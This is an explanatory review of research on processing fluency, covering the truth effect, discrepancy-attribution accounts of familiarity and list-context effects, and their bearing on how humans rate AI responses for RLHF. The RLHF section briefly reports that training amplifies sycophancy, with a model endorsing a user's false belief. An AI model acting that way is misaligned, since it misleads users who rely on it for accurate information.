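# Relative fluency and contrast effects in side-by-side comparisons

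## Ease of processing and the ways people are asked to judge

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, reads or recalls something, and the feeling that accompanies it. It affects judgments that seem to have little to do with it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, list some findings: people judge names to be famous when they perceive them easily, believe statements they read easily, and overestimate how common a thing is when examples come readily to mind.

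The same influence may affect the judgments that AI developers collect about their systems. Suppose a language model gives two equally correct answers to a question, and one is slightly easier to read. A person might see both answers and pick the better one, or see only one answer and score it from 1 to 5. Does the small difference in ease affect the judgment more when the person sees both?

Experiments with pictures and trivia statements suggest that ease of processing affects judgment mainly when the items vary in ease, or when an item is easier to process than the person expected. This gives some reason to think that ease would affect judgments more when people compare responses side by side than when they judge each one alone. For AI responses, this is still an inference, because no published experiment appears to have had people judge the same responses both ways while varying only how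 easy they were to read.

### How experimenters vary ease

*Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness* (Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman, 2002) defines fluency as the speed and accuracy with which a person processes a stimulus. It distinguishes perceptual fluency in identifying a stimulus's physical form, conceptual fluency in grasping its meaning, and retrieval fluency in recalling something from memory. An AI response can be perceptually easy because of its font and layout, and conceptually easy because of its wording and the order of its ideas.

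Varying print contrast is one of the simplest ways to change perceptual fluency. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed people statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that contrasted more or less strongly with a white background. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Because print color is not evidence of whether a statement is true, the result is a fluency effect rather than a reasonable inference.

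With pictures, experimenters can add visual noise or shorten the exposure. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, did both. They used simple line drawings of everyday objects, such as an anchor or a spoon, and covered some with random grain. Each drawing stayed on the screen for 100, 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds, and a half-second mask of pure noise then cut off further visual processing.

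Repetition makes things easier to process because the perceiver has met them before. In one procedure that Reber and colleagues describe, participants press a button when they recognize a word slowly emerging from a pattern that hides it. They recognize words they have seen before sooner than new ones. The earlier encounter need not involve the same item. In an experiment by Buchner, participants memorized strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, then identified new strings faster if they followed the grammar than if they broke it. Buchner's experiment is closer to the situation of someone reading AI responses, who seldom sees the same response twice but sees the same phrases all the time.

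Most of these methods change the item as well as how easy it is to process, since a sharper picture also looks different. Priming leaves the item unchanged. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe a study in which an outline flashed for 25 milliseconds before each picture. The outline matched either the coming picture or a different one, and participants found the pictures prettier after a matching outline. Few methods make text easier to process without changing it. An editor who makes a response easier to read will usually also change its length, precision or tone, and a judge may have good reasons to care about those.

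### Actual ease and felt ease

Researchers measure ease either by performance, usually response time or accuracy, or by asking people. Forster and colleagues asked, "How easy was the perception of the presented stimulus?" and had people answer on a seven-point scale. Komar, Buchner and Bell (2026), in *Testing the validity of fluency as a metacognitive cue*, had 350 people listen to sequences of eight spoken words and rate how hard or easy the words were to process, from −6 to +6. Sequences from a single category, such as birds, had an average rating of 3.74, compared with 2.51 for sequences that mixed eight categories.

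Response times measure how easy processing actually is (what Reber and colleagues call objective fluency), and self-reports measure how easy it feels, or subjective fluency. The two usually go together but are distinct. *Exploring "fringe" consciousness* (2004) reports an experiment in which print contrast affected whether people could detect briefly shown words, but not whether they could identify words shown for longer. Font affected identification but not detection. Both contrast and font changed how easy the words felt. A single feeling of ease therefore seems to combine several stages of processing, and people cannot easily tell which stage produced it.

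How easy something feels to process can also mislead people about how well they will perform. In the main experiment by Komar and colleagues, participants predicted that background sequences of words from a single category would disturb their memory for digits less than mixed sequences would, but both kinds disturbed it equally. A similar prediction was correct when the sequences differed in whether the words rhymed, because similarity of sound affects that memory task, while similarity of meaning hardly does.

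Response time may therefore be a poor measure of the feeling of ease. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* examines why people expect to remember words better when they are in large print. Response time accounted for only 6% of the font-size effect in one experiment and 18% in another. It may have missed much of the feeling, as the researchers suggest. Part of the remainder may also reflect a belief that large print is memorable, which requires no feeling of ease.

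*Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* supports distinguishing between ease of processing, the experience of ease, and the judgment. Its participants processed some material faster without judging it differently. Because the researchers did not measure the feeling of ease, they could not tell whether participants had felt no difference or had felt one but not used it. However, asking about the feeling may prompt reflection that changes the judgment. As a precaution, Forster and colleagues collected ratings of ease and liking in separate blocks and told participants that the blocks were independent.

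### Ease compared with what

Absolute fluency is how easy something is to process. Relative fluency is that ease compared with the level a person uses as a standard. Someone who expects to lift a heavy barbell and instead lifts a plastic dummy will notice at once how light it is. If told beforehand that it was plastic, the same person would not find its lightness notable, because the weight would match what they expected.

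The barbell illustrates an internal standard, which the person brings to the task. Other items can supply an external one. A clear picture after a run of blurred ones is easy by comparison, whatever the viewer expected at the outset. Unkelbach and Greifeneder's account covers both kinds of standard. They propose that people notice ease when it differs markedly from a baseline, from what they expect in the context, or from comparable mental processes. In an example they borrow, nobody at the family breakfast table remarks on how easily they recognize the others, but a stranger at the table would stand out immediately, as would a friend's face in a crowd of strangers. They also allow that people can probably report on their ease without any such difference if something, such as a direct question, draws their attention to it.

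Internal standards matter most in discrepancy attribution, the account on which people notice a gap between expected and actual ease and then attribute it to a cause, such as having met the item before. These standards also allow relative fluency to affect AI responses that are scored one at a time. A person who has read several hundred responses has a fair idea of how a response usually reads, and can find the next one surprisingly easy or hard to read with nothing beside it. In a side-by-side comparison, a response may be easier to read than its rival but harder than the reader has come to expect, so the two standards can conflict.

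### Lists, pairs and single items

In a between-participants design, one group of people judges easy items and another group judges hard ones. In a within-participants design, each person judges both. Forster and colleagues used the contrast between these designs as their test. In their first experiment half the participants saw only clear drawings and half saw only noisy ones, and in the second experiment everyone saw both kinds. (Exposure time varied for every participant in both experiments, so even the first was not free of variation in ease.)

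In a uniform list, the items are all equally easy or all equally hard, while in a mixed list they vary in ease. Only a mixed list lets a person compare an easy item with harder ones from the same list. It can therefore produce a contrast effect, in which the judgment of an item shifts away from the items around it.

A mixed list is still not a side-by-side comparison. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) define joint evaluation as judging several options that are present at the same time and can be compared, and separate evaluation as judging each option in isolation. They treat the distinction as a continuum. In pure separate evaluation, each person judges only one option. When one person judges several options at different times, the evaluation is still separate but has what they call a joint "flavor", because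 the person may remember an earlier option and compare.

Most mixed-list experiments on fluency fall in that middle region. Each statement or picture appears alone, people are asked only about that item, and any comparison with earlier items is incidental and relies on memory. Someone choosing between two AI responses can see and reread both, and has been told to compare them. Comparing them might make a difference in ease more noticeable. It might instead expose a difference in substance that the person would have missed in a single response, making ease matter less. Results from mixed lists cannot show which happens.

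### Ratings and pairwise labels

People who judge AI responses for training or testing mostly give one of two kinds of answer. A single-response rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale. A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt the person prefers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples of each. Its sample rating scale runs from 1, for an incorrect or unhelpful response, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Because clarity is one of the criteria, a rater who gives some credit for easy reading is following instructions. It becomes a problem when raters give ease more credit than the developer intended, or mistake it for correctness.

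Pairwise scales differ in whether they allow a tie. The textbook's five-point version runs from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B, with a tie in the middle. An eight-point version has no midpoint, so a person who finds two answers equally good must still lean one way, and a slight difference in ease could decide which. Developers have reduced even eight-point ratings to a win or loss before training. The winning response is also only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be correct or both wrong.

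Pairwise labels and single-response ratings differ in both the number of responses people see and the kind of answer they give. Hsee and colleagues call the first evaluation mode, which can be joint or separate, and the second evaluation scale. If ease of processing mattered more in a choice between two responses than in a 1-to-5 rating of one, the cause might be either the presence of the second response or the act of choosing. One study that Hsee and colleagues review avoids this problem by asking for the same kind of answer in both modes. Participants named a salary for a job candidate after seeing either that candidate alone or two candidates together. A comparable study of AI responses would ask for the same 1-to-5 score whether people saw one response or two.

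A dataset of "pairs" may not record side-by-side judgments, because researchers sometimes build the pairs afterwards from separate ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verbalized Sampling* for their main test of typicality bias, which is a preference for text to which a base language model assigns high probability. The test held correctness fixed.

### Why a small bias in the labels matters

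The human judgments that developers train on are mostly comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score *r*, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the widely used Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that people prefer A to B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), so equal scores give a probability of one half. Labelers' random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a bias they share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which a shared bias moves the preference for one of two evenly matched responses from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the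 labels exactly then scores that response higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. This difference is small for one pair, but if it recurs across many pairs, training pushes the language model toward the trait that labelers favored. Shapira and colleagues demonstrate this kind of amplification for sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. Whether training also amplifies ease of reading depends on whether labelers share a bias toward it and how large that bias is.

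## How ease that exceeds expectation produces a feeling of familiarity

A feeling of familiarity is the sense of having encountered something before, whether or not one has. An earlier encounter makes an item easier to process, so ease is a sensible clue to whether one has occurred. In the 1980s, Jacoby and other memory researchers proposed that people use this clue, attributing the ease of processing an item to an earlier encounter and so feeling that the item is familiar.

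Whittlesea and Williams (1998) concluded in *Why do strangers feel familiar, but friends don't?* that ease of processing produces a feeling of familiarity only when the person does not expect it. A clerk from a local store can seem strongly familiar when met unexpectedly on a bus. The faces of one's family at breakfast bring no special feeling of familiarity, although they are among the easiest to process.

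### The steps of the account

The bus passenger assumes the other people on the bus are strangers and so expects their faces to take some effort to process. Meanwhile, the passenger's mind monitors its own processing. The clerk's face is much easier to process than a stranger's should be, so the mind detects a mismatch and looks for a cause. If the passenger recognizes the clerk at once, the cause is obvious and nothing more happens. If not, a past meeting is a plausible cause, and the passenger feels sure of having seen this person somewhere. The search for a cause is unconscious, so the passenger is aware only of the feeling.

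Processing does not always leave such a gap. Tam (2006), in *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory*, repeats Whittlesea's example of a sentence in which the teachers at a music academy identify a boy as a "child progeny." Some readers notice nothing wrong, which Whittlesea calls coherence. Others recognize that the word should be "prodigy," which is incongruity. A third group senses something odd but cannot identify it. Whittlesea reserves the term "discrepancy" for this last case, the only one in which readers look for a cause outside the sentence, such as tiredness or having read it before.

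### The 1998 experiments

Whittlesea and Williams tested the idea with words and invented words. In one experiment people studied a list that mixed natural words (BOTTLE), nonwords that sound like real words when spoken (PHRAUG, which sounds like "frog"), and other nonwords (BELINT). They then saw studied and new items one at a time, read each aloud, and said whether it had been on the list. A second experiment used nonwords that are easy to pronounce but do not sound like any word (HENSION) and nonwords that are hard to pronounce (STOFWUS). It also had people decide whether each item was a word before they made the memory judgment. The important figure is the rate of false recognition, the share of new items that people said they had studied. Tam gives the rates:

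| Experiment | Type of item | Speed of reading aloud | False recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHRAUG | Natural words (BOTTLE) | Fastest | 19% |
| PHRAUG | Nonwords that sound like words (PHRAUG) | Middle | 43% |
| PHRAUG | Other nonwords (BELINT) | Slowest | 14% |
| HENSION | Natural words (CURTAIN) | Fastest | 16% |
| HENSION | Easily pronounced nonwords (HENSION) | Middle | 37% |
| HENSION | Hard-to-pronounce nonwords (STOFWUS) | Slowest | 9% |

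In both experiments, false recognitions were most common for items read at intermediate speed. If familiarity depended only on ease, they would have been most common for natural words, which people read fastest, or, if familiarity fell as ease rose, for the slowest nonwords. Something besides reading speed must therefore be involved.

Whittlesea and Williams proposed that the feeling of familiarity comes from surprise. PHRAUG looks like nonsense, so the reader expects no meaning and is surprised that it sounds like a familiar word, "frog." HENSION is so easy to say that the reader expects it to have a meaning and is surprised that it has none. There is no such surprise with CURTAIN, which is easy to say and has a meaning, or with STOFWUS, which is hard to say and has none.

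The researchers later looked for this mismatch directly. One group of people judged whether the items were easy to pronounce, and another judged whether they resembled English words. People judged HENSION-type items easy to pronounce on 91% of trials but English-like on only 57%, compared with 99% and 84% for natural words. The mismatch was largest for the HENSION type, but its size did not consistently match the rate of false recognition. STOFWUS-type items scored 35% and 14%, a wider gap than for natural words, yet they drew fewer false recognitions than natural words in the 1998 experiment. The two questions also measure different things, so the difference between the percentages is at best a rough guide to the mismatch.

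### The same item against a different standard

If familiarity depends on a gap between expected and actual ease, then changing what people expect should change how familiar the same item feels. Whittlesea and Williams (2000), in *The source of feelings of familiarity*, tested this with nonwords like HENSION. In one experiment, people sometimes judged a nonword such as PINGLE straight after reading it aloud, and sometimes first chose which of two other nonwords, BINGLE or PINGET, rhymed with it. Whittlesea and Williams expected the rhyming task to make the nonword's easy pronunciation seem less odd, because it gave people something to do with a meaningless item. False recognition was 28% without the task and 23% with it.

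Another experiment put the test item at the end of a sentence, such as "The old priest gave the nuns his ..." Nonwords such as HENSION were plainly wrong there, and people falsely recognized only 8% of them. They falsely recognized 10% of real words that made no sense in the sentence, such as TUNNEL, and 21% of words that fitted, such as BLESSING.

Tam points out that both results have simpler explanations. BINGLE looks and sounds like PINGLE, so people may have attributed the ease of processing PINGLE to the rhyme they had just seen. Similarly, Jacoby and Whitehouse found in 1989 that people called a word in a memory test old more often if it had first been flashed for 16 milliseconds, but less often if it had been shown for 600 milliseconds, long enough to be noticed. A nonword at the end of a meaningful sentence may be hard to process, in which case there is no ease to explain.

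Tam also objects that HENSION's familiarity in the 1998 experiment may have depended on the other items on the list as well as on any expectation about meaning. That list mixed HENSION with harder items like STOFWUS, whereas in the sentence experiment HENSION was the hardest item. The rhyme experiment does not resolve this, because it used only HENSION-type nonwords. People still falsely recognized more than a quarter of them, but there was no other type of item to show whether that rate was high.

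In the first part of *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001), Whittlesea and Williams extended the account to nonlinguistic material, including music. They also reported that people do not notice discrepancies automatically. Noticing one depends on the attitude people take toward their own processing, which depends on the task. So two people could read the same item with the same ease and differ in whether it felt familiar.

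The same paper took up the revelation effect, in which people are more likely to call an item old if they have just worked it out from a disguised form. Dougal and Schooler's *Discovery Misattribution* examined a related effect with anagrams. People called 56% of the words old after solving the anagram and 42% after failing to solve it and being shown the answer. If ease alone explained this, people would also have called more words old after solving anagrams with just two letters swapped than after solving ones with all five letters scrambled, but they did not. Dougal and Schooler think people mistake the "aha" of a solution for the experience of remembering. That fits an account based on surprise, though the excitement of solving a problem may produce the effect without any comparison between expected and actual ease.

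### Surprise when an expectation comes true

Whittlesea and Williams (2001), in the second part of *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis*, tested whether an expectation can surprise people when it comes true, as well as when it fails. They again presented test words as the endings of sentences. "She cleaned the kitchen floor with a ..." leads the reader to expect a cleaning tool but leaves open whether it will be a broom, a mop or a rag. When the word BROOM appeared after a short pause, people were more inclined to say they had studied it, even when they had not.

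The effect depended on uncertainty. The last word did not feel familiar when the sentence allowed only one ending, as in "The rolling stone gathers no MOSS," or when the word merely suited the sentence, as in "She couldn't find a place to put the BROOM." The predictive sentences also lost their effect without the quarter-second pause. Whittlesea and Williams compare the pause to waiting for the other shoe to drop, when the listener knows that something is coming and is still startled by it.

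These results are harder than the nonword results to explain by absolute ease. A pause might make the last word easier to process by giving people time to prepare for it. But MOSS should be at least as easy to process after its sentence as BROOM is after its own, and MOSS did not feel more familiar. The difference is that only BROOM's sentence leaves some doubt about what the last word will be.

HENSION surprises readers because they expect a meaning and don't get one, whereas BROOM surprises them by fitting a loose expectation unexpectedly well. Whittlesea and Williams compare the surprise at BROOM to a teacher's reaction when a mediocre student hands in excellent work. The teacher would not be surprised by the same work from an excellent student.

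Not every surprise produces a feeling of familiarity. In a footnote to *False memory following rapidly presented lists* (2005), Whittlesea, Masson and Hughes recall an experiment in which some participants read the line "Row, row, row your GOAT." Many laughed at such endings, but the endings did not make them more likely to say they remembered the word. The researchers propose that GOAT seems surprisingly wrong, whereas PHRAUG fits surprisingly well. This is plausible, but it adds a condition after the result was known, and HENSION, which never acquires a meaning, does not obviously meet that condition.

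### Are false memories surprising?

The main challenge came when Whittlesea applied the account to a well-known memory illusion. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure, people study a list of words, such as "bed, blanket, night," that are all associated with a word not on the list, here "sleep." On a later test they often say they saw "sleep." The usual explanation is that the studied words activate the missing one in memory. Whittlesea argued in 2002 that people are instead surprised by how easily they grasp the meaning of "sleep" after studying related words, and that they attribute this surprise to having seen the word.

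Whittlesea and colleagues supported this with experiments in which the illusion disappeared when they prevented the missing word from surprising people. One method was to have people come up with the missing word themselves after studying the list. But they did not measure surprise, and coming up with the word could have had other effects. In 2001, Libby and Neisser had found a similar reduction in the illusion, which they attributed to a shift from remembering the gist of a list to remembering its exact words, rather than to surprise.

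In *False memories are not surprising*, Karpicke, McCabe and Roediger (2008) had 20 students study 14 lists of 15 words. For each word on the test, the students answered "How surprised are you to see this word on the test?" and then said whether it was old or new. On a scale from 1 (very surprised) to 5 (not very surprised), the missing associates of the studied lists averaged 3.6, the same as the studied words. Words from lists they had not studied averaged 2.8. The students called 64% of the missing associates old, compared with 57% of the studied words. When a word surprised them, they tended to call it new, the opposite of what Whittlesea's account predicts.

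In three further experiments, people answered different questions about each word. In one, they rated how much they had expected to see it, and gave the missing associates a higher rating than the words they had studied (3.6 against 3.3). In another, they rated the missing associates slightly more unusual than the studied words, but the difference was the same when they had not studied the related list, so studying the list was not the reason. In the third, they rated missing associates and studied words about equally easy to read, and tended to call the easier words of both kinds old. Karpicke and colleagues take this last result as support for Jacoby's older view that ease leads to familiarity without surprise. The effect could also run the other way, since a word that someone already takes to be old may seem easier to read.

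One could reply that the surprise is unconscious, so ratings cannot capture it. Karpicke and colleagues answer that surprise is conscious by definition, and that Whittlesea and colleagues had themselves written that people consciously experience it. This is a fair answer to the 2005 version of the account, but other versions are harder to test this way. In *Attributions of Fluency*, Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus describe the discrepancy as something a person consciously experiences *as* familiarity. Someone who has already attributed the discrepancy to the past would then report familiarity rather than surprise.

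The account can also be defended on the wording of the questions. People said they were not surprised to see "sleep" on a test after studying "bed" and "blanket." But the account concerns surprise at how easily the word was processed, and a person can expect a word and still find it easier to process than expected. None of the four experiments asked about this.

Even if these replies succeed, they show only that the ratings don't refute the account. They don't provide evidence that surprise causes the illusion, and the usual explanation has the advantage of predicting which lists produce it. The more strongly the studied words call the missing word to mind, the more often people falsely remember it. For this illusion, the evidence favors Karpicke and colleagues. They limit their criticism to it and allow that words like HENSION may be surprising, though they note that nobody seemed to have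 asked people whether they were surprised.

### Testing the account when nobody measures expected ease

The dispute points to a weakness in most of this research. If researchers infer a discrepancy only from a high rate of false recognition, using the discrepancy to explain that rate is circular. A word that fits its sentence counts as "surprisingly coherent" if it feels familiar and merely coherent if it does not. Tam warns that such a flexible account could become impossible to refute.

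Tam tried to get around the problem by changing the supposed ingredients of the discrepancy in four experiments. Each started from a prediction about what should happen to items like HENSION:

- Tam told people how long they had taken to pronounce each item, and on some trials falsified the time by 350 milliseconds so that HENSION-type items seemed slower than they were. This should have made them less surprising. False recognition was 37% with true feedback, with false feedback and with none.
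- Tam next labeled each pronunciation "fast," "average" or "slow" at random. Across all types of item, false recognition was 37% after "fast" and 32% after "slow." People seem to have made some use of the label, but HENSION-type items still drew the most errors.
- In the third experiment some participants did not read the items aloud but decided whether each was a word, a task in which HENSION-type items were slowest. They still drew more false recognitions than the STOFWUS type, about 34% against 28%.
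- Finally, Tam gave the nonwords invented meanings. A "hension" became a style of Peruvian pottery. With a meaning supplied, its easy pronunciation should no longer have been odd, and false recognition should have fallen. For nonwords of this type it rose from 36% to 45%, and it rose somewhat for the other items as well.

The experiment with invented meanings is the most damaging to the surprise explanation, because it supplied the meaning whose absence was supposed to cause the surprise. But Tam could not independently confirm that any of the four changes had altered what people expected. In the word-or-nonword task, for example, people may have pronounced the items silently and so kept their usual sense of how easy the items were.

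Tam's own explanation combines absolute ease with a second process. Real words are memorable, so a person who sees CURTAIN and has no memory of it can reason that it was probably not on the list. Nonwords are less memorable, so people have less basis for this reasoning and rely on ease instead, and HENSION is easier than STOFWUS. Together, the two processes produce a peak in false recognition for items like HENSION without any surprise. In support, Tam found that making items more memorable lowered false recognition of new ones. Cleary, Morris and Langley (2007) suggest another alternative in *Recognition Memory for Novel Stimuli*: new items with a regular, word-like structure may draw extra false recognitions only when they also resemble the items people studied.

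The 1998 rates therefore rule out absolute ease as the whole explanation, but they do not establish that surprise is the missing part. The sentence experiments are better evidence for surprise because BROOM is equally memorable, and equally similar to the studied words, with or without a pause before it.

A more decisive test would measure expected ease before the item appears. Let *E* be how easy the item actually is and *X* how easy the person expected it to be. A simple model of familiarity is

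*F* = *a* + *bE* − *cX*.

*c* is zero if only absolute ease matters and greater than zero if the gap matters. In the second case, an item of fixed ease feels less familiar to someone who expected more ease. Experimenters could change *X* without changing the test item by showing a run of easy or hard items first. One group could predict how easy the next item will be, a second could rate its actual ease, and a third could make only the memory judgment, so that questions about ease would not affect that judgment. The account also predicts that *c* will shrink toward zero when people can see why the item was easy. This design would suit cases where something is easier than expected. HENSION would need separate measures for pronunciation and meaning, because the surprise there comes from the mismatch between the two.

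### A single response read alone

Readers can compare ease with their own expectations, so on this account, ease can affect how they judge a response even without another response to compare it with. For example, the ease of reading a clear answer about tax law should affect readers more if they expected a dense answer than if they expected a clear one. Readers may interpret this ease differently depending on the question they are asked. They might take it as a sign of truth if asked whether the answer is correct, or as a sign of quality if asked how good it is.

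Seeing the cause of the ease might prevent this, as it did when people noticed the word that Jacoby and Whitehouse had shown them beforehand. Readers can easily see that large type or a bulleted list makes a response easier to read, but a familiar turn of phrase is harder to spot. General warnings may not help much. In their 1998 research, Whittlesea and Williams told some participants that certain nonwords were designed to be easy, labeled those items on the test, and advised participants to discount their ease. Participants still falsely recognized them more often than the other items.

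These experiments tested memory for single words, so applying them to judgments of the quality of a page of text is an extrapolation. Mantonakis and colleagues make the stronger claim that ease affects judgment only when it is surprising. If they are right, a rater who has read hundreds of equally smooth responses will expect smoothness, so it will no longer affect the score.

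## Judgments of truth, liking and wrongness when ease varies within a list

Psychologists have used trivia statements, pictures and descriptions of wrongdoing to test whether ease of processing loses its influence on judgments once people expect it. They have mostly varied the items around the one being judged. If people judge ease against a standard, an easy statement should seem truer among harder statements than among equally easy ones.

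Most of the experiments support this. The evidence is strongest for photographs shown beside trivia claims. The evidence for repetition comes from few experiments, and the evidence for print contrast has weakened because a recent attempt to reproduce the main finding failed.

### Repeated items with and without new ones

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the truth effect or the illusory truth effect. Similarly, people like an unfamiliar stimulus more after seeing it repeatedly, which is called the mere-exposure effect. A common explanation for both is that repetition makes things easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth or respond to it with liking.

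In a typical truth-effect experiment, people first read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate a list that mixes these statements with new ones. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) asked whether the truth and mere-exposure effects depend on this mixing. In two experiments, they compared ratings of repeated items in mixed lists with ratings in lists of only repeated items. Repetition strongly raised both truth and liking ratings in the mixed lists. In the uniform lists it raised neither, and participants found the repeated items no more attractive than a control group did. Forster and colleagues later found that people's liking of clear and noisy drawings depended on the list in a similar way.

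Participants had encountered the repeated items before, so these items were presumably equally easy to process in both conditions. The uniform list lacked only the harder items that would have made that ease stand out.

The result also has a less interesting explanation. People who expect a quiz to contain about as many true statements as false ones may spread their answers across the scale whatever the list contains. If repetition made every statement seem slightly truer, they might just require more of a statement before rating it highly. Their beliefs would then have changed even in the uniform list, but the ratings would not have shown it. This problem does not arise when people choose between two options, because a choice records only which option ranked higher.

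### Do new statements lose credibility?

Researchers measure the truth effect in two ways. The between-items criterion is the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new statements in the same test. The within-items criterion is a statement's rating at its second encounter minus its rating at the first.

Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, measured the effect in two ways. In their first experiment, 166 people sorted 20 trivia statements, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon," into categories such as geography and entertainment. After a ten-minute filler task, they rated these statements and 20 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Repeated statements averaged 3.83 and new ones 3.64, a between-items effect of 0.19 points. In the second experiment, 116 psychology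 students rated statements in three sessions about a week apart. They saw some statements in two sessions, so the researchers could compare the first rating with the second.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found a larger average effect between items than within items. The averages were 0.53 standard deviations between items and 0.39 within items, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026).

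The gap between these figures may reflect a drop in the ratings of new statements. Both measures start from the rating of a repeated statement in the later test. The between-items criterion subtracts the rating of a new statement in that test, where it appears among repeated ones. The within-items criterion subtracts the rating that the repeated statement received at the first encounter, when all the statements were new. A larger between-items difference therefore means that new statements were rated lower among repeated statements than among other new ones. On the published averages, repeated statements gain 0.39 and new statements lose 0.14. A contrast effect would produce this pattern, since new statements are harder to process than the repeated ones in a mixed list.

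The earlier model of familiarity, adapted to truth, shows how much comparison these figures imply. Suppose the rating of a statement is

*T* = *a* + *bE* − *cX*,

where *E* is again the item's actual ease, but *X* is now the average ease of the list. Let repetition raise *E* by one unit. When half the list is repeated, *X* rises by half a unit. The model then predicts:

| Comparison | Predicted effect of repetition |
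|---|---|
| Repeated against new statements in a half-and-half list | *b* |
| The same statement, first in an all-new list and then in a half-and-half list | *b* − *c*/2 |
| One group rating only repeated statements against another rating only new ones | *b* − *c* |

The published averages give *b* = 0.53 and *c* = 0.28, so two groups with uniform lists should still differ by 0.25, about half the usual effect. For the effect to vanish in uniform lists, as it did in the 2009 experiments, *c* would have to equal *b*, and the within-items effect would be only about 0.27. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that comparison produces part of the truth effect, while the 2009 experiments suggest that it produces nearly all of it.

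This calculation is rough because the two averages come from partly different studies. The within-items criterion also requires people to judge truth at the first encounter, which may itself weaken the effect. In 2014, Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no truth effect when people rated the same statements twice within ten minutes. Calio and colleagues suggest that people may have remembered their earlier answers, or that the repeated task made them skeptical. In the newer meta-analysis, which used only the between-items criterion, the effect was 0.10 when people had judged truth at the first exposure and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The within-items effect could therefore be smaller even if new statements lost no perceived truth.

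Ratings from Calio and colleagues allow a rough check, and they show no such loss. In a pretest, other people gave the same sets of statements an average rating of about 3.55. New statements in the mixed tests of the first experiment averaged slightly higher, at 3.64 in one session and 3.60 in another a week later. But the pretest drew on a pool of 404 statements, many of them less ambiguous, so its raters may have used a different standard.

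The average effect in the same experiment is a poor guide to individuals. About 64% of participants rated repeated statements higher in the first session. The size of a person's effect in that session was almost unrelated to its size a week later (a correlation of 0.04), probably because the measure is so unreliable for any one person. A developer could not use a test like this to screen out labelers prone to the truth effect.

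### What later studies of repetition add

The 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. The average truth effect was 0.37 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The average was 0.38 in designs where each person rated both repeated and new statements, and 0.17 in designs where one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

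The analysis is weak evidence that the design makes no difference, because 361 of its 366 effects came from designs in which each person rated both kinds of statement. The other five gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than usual. Some experiments report a truth effect between groups, so the claim that it always disappears in uniform lists is too strong.

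Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, nevertheless describe relative fluency as apparently decisive. Their database combines individual answers from 59 studies with 12,249 participants, but for this point they cite the 2009 paper and its two experiments. Researchers have rarely varied the makeup of the list. In an earlier release of the database, exactly half the statements were repeated in about 89% of the procedures.

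In the model above, the rating of a repeated statement falls steadily as the share of repeated statements rises, because *X* rises with it. An experiment could test this with lists in which a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the statements were repeated. A steady decline in ratings would suggest that people compare each statement with the average of the list. A sudden drop only when all the statements were repeated would suggest that a few harder statements are enough to make ease noticeable.

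### Photographs beside trivia claims

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, removed the comparison in stages. They showed people difficult claims one at a time, such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches." A claim could appear alone, with a related photo (a bowl of macadamia nuts) or with an unrelated one (a trash can). None of the photos showed whether the claim was true. A related photo might still make the claim easier to think about by bringing relevant ideas to mind, while an unrelated one might make it harder.

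In the first three experiments, each person saw claims without photos, claims with related photos and claims with unrelated photos. In the fifth and sixth, each person saw half the claims without photos and half with photos that were always related or always unrelated. In the last two, each person saw only one kind of claim. Participants answered "true" or "false" online in every experiment except the fourth. The researchers measured bias, meaning how readily people answered "true" whether or not a claim was true. Their pooled estimates below include 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean people were more willing to answer "true" than they were for claims without photos.

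| What each person saw | Participants | Related photo | Unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | 628 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| One kind of photo, and no photos | 381 | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Only one kind of claim | 602 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

Related photos made claims seem truer only when the same person also saw claims without photos. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on variation within the list, because the confidence interval for related photos in the last row does not overlap those in the rows above, and each row pools at least two experiments.

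The effects were small. In the first experiment, claims with related photos and claims without differed by 0.20 standard deviations. The pattern was similar in the fourth experiment, in which 65 students in a laboratory rated 87 false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). Claims with related photos averaged 5.25, those with unrelated photos 5.11, and those without photos 5.06.

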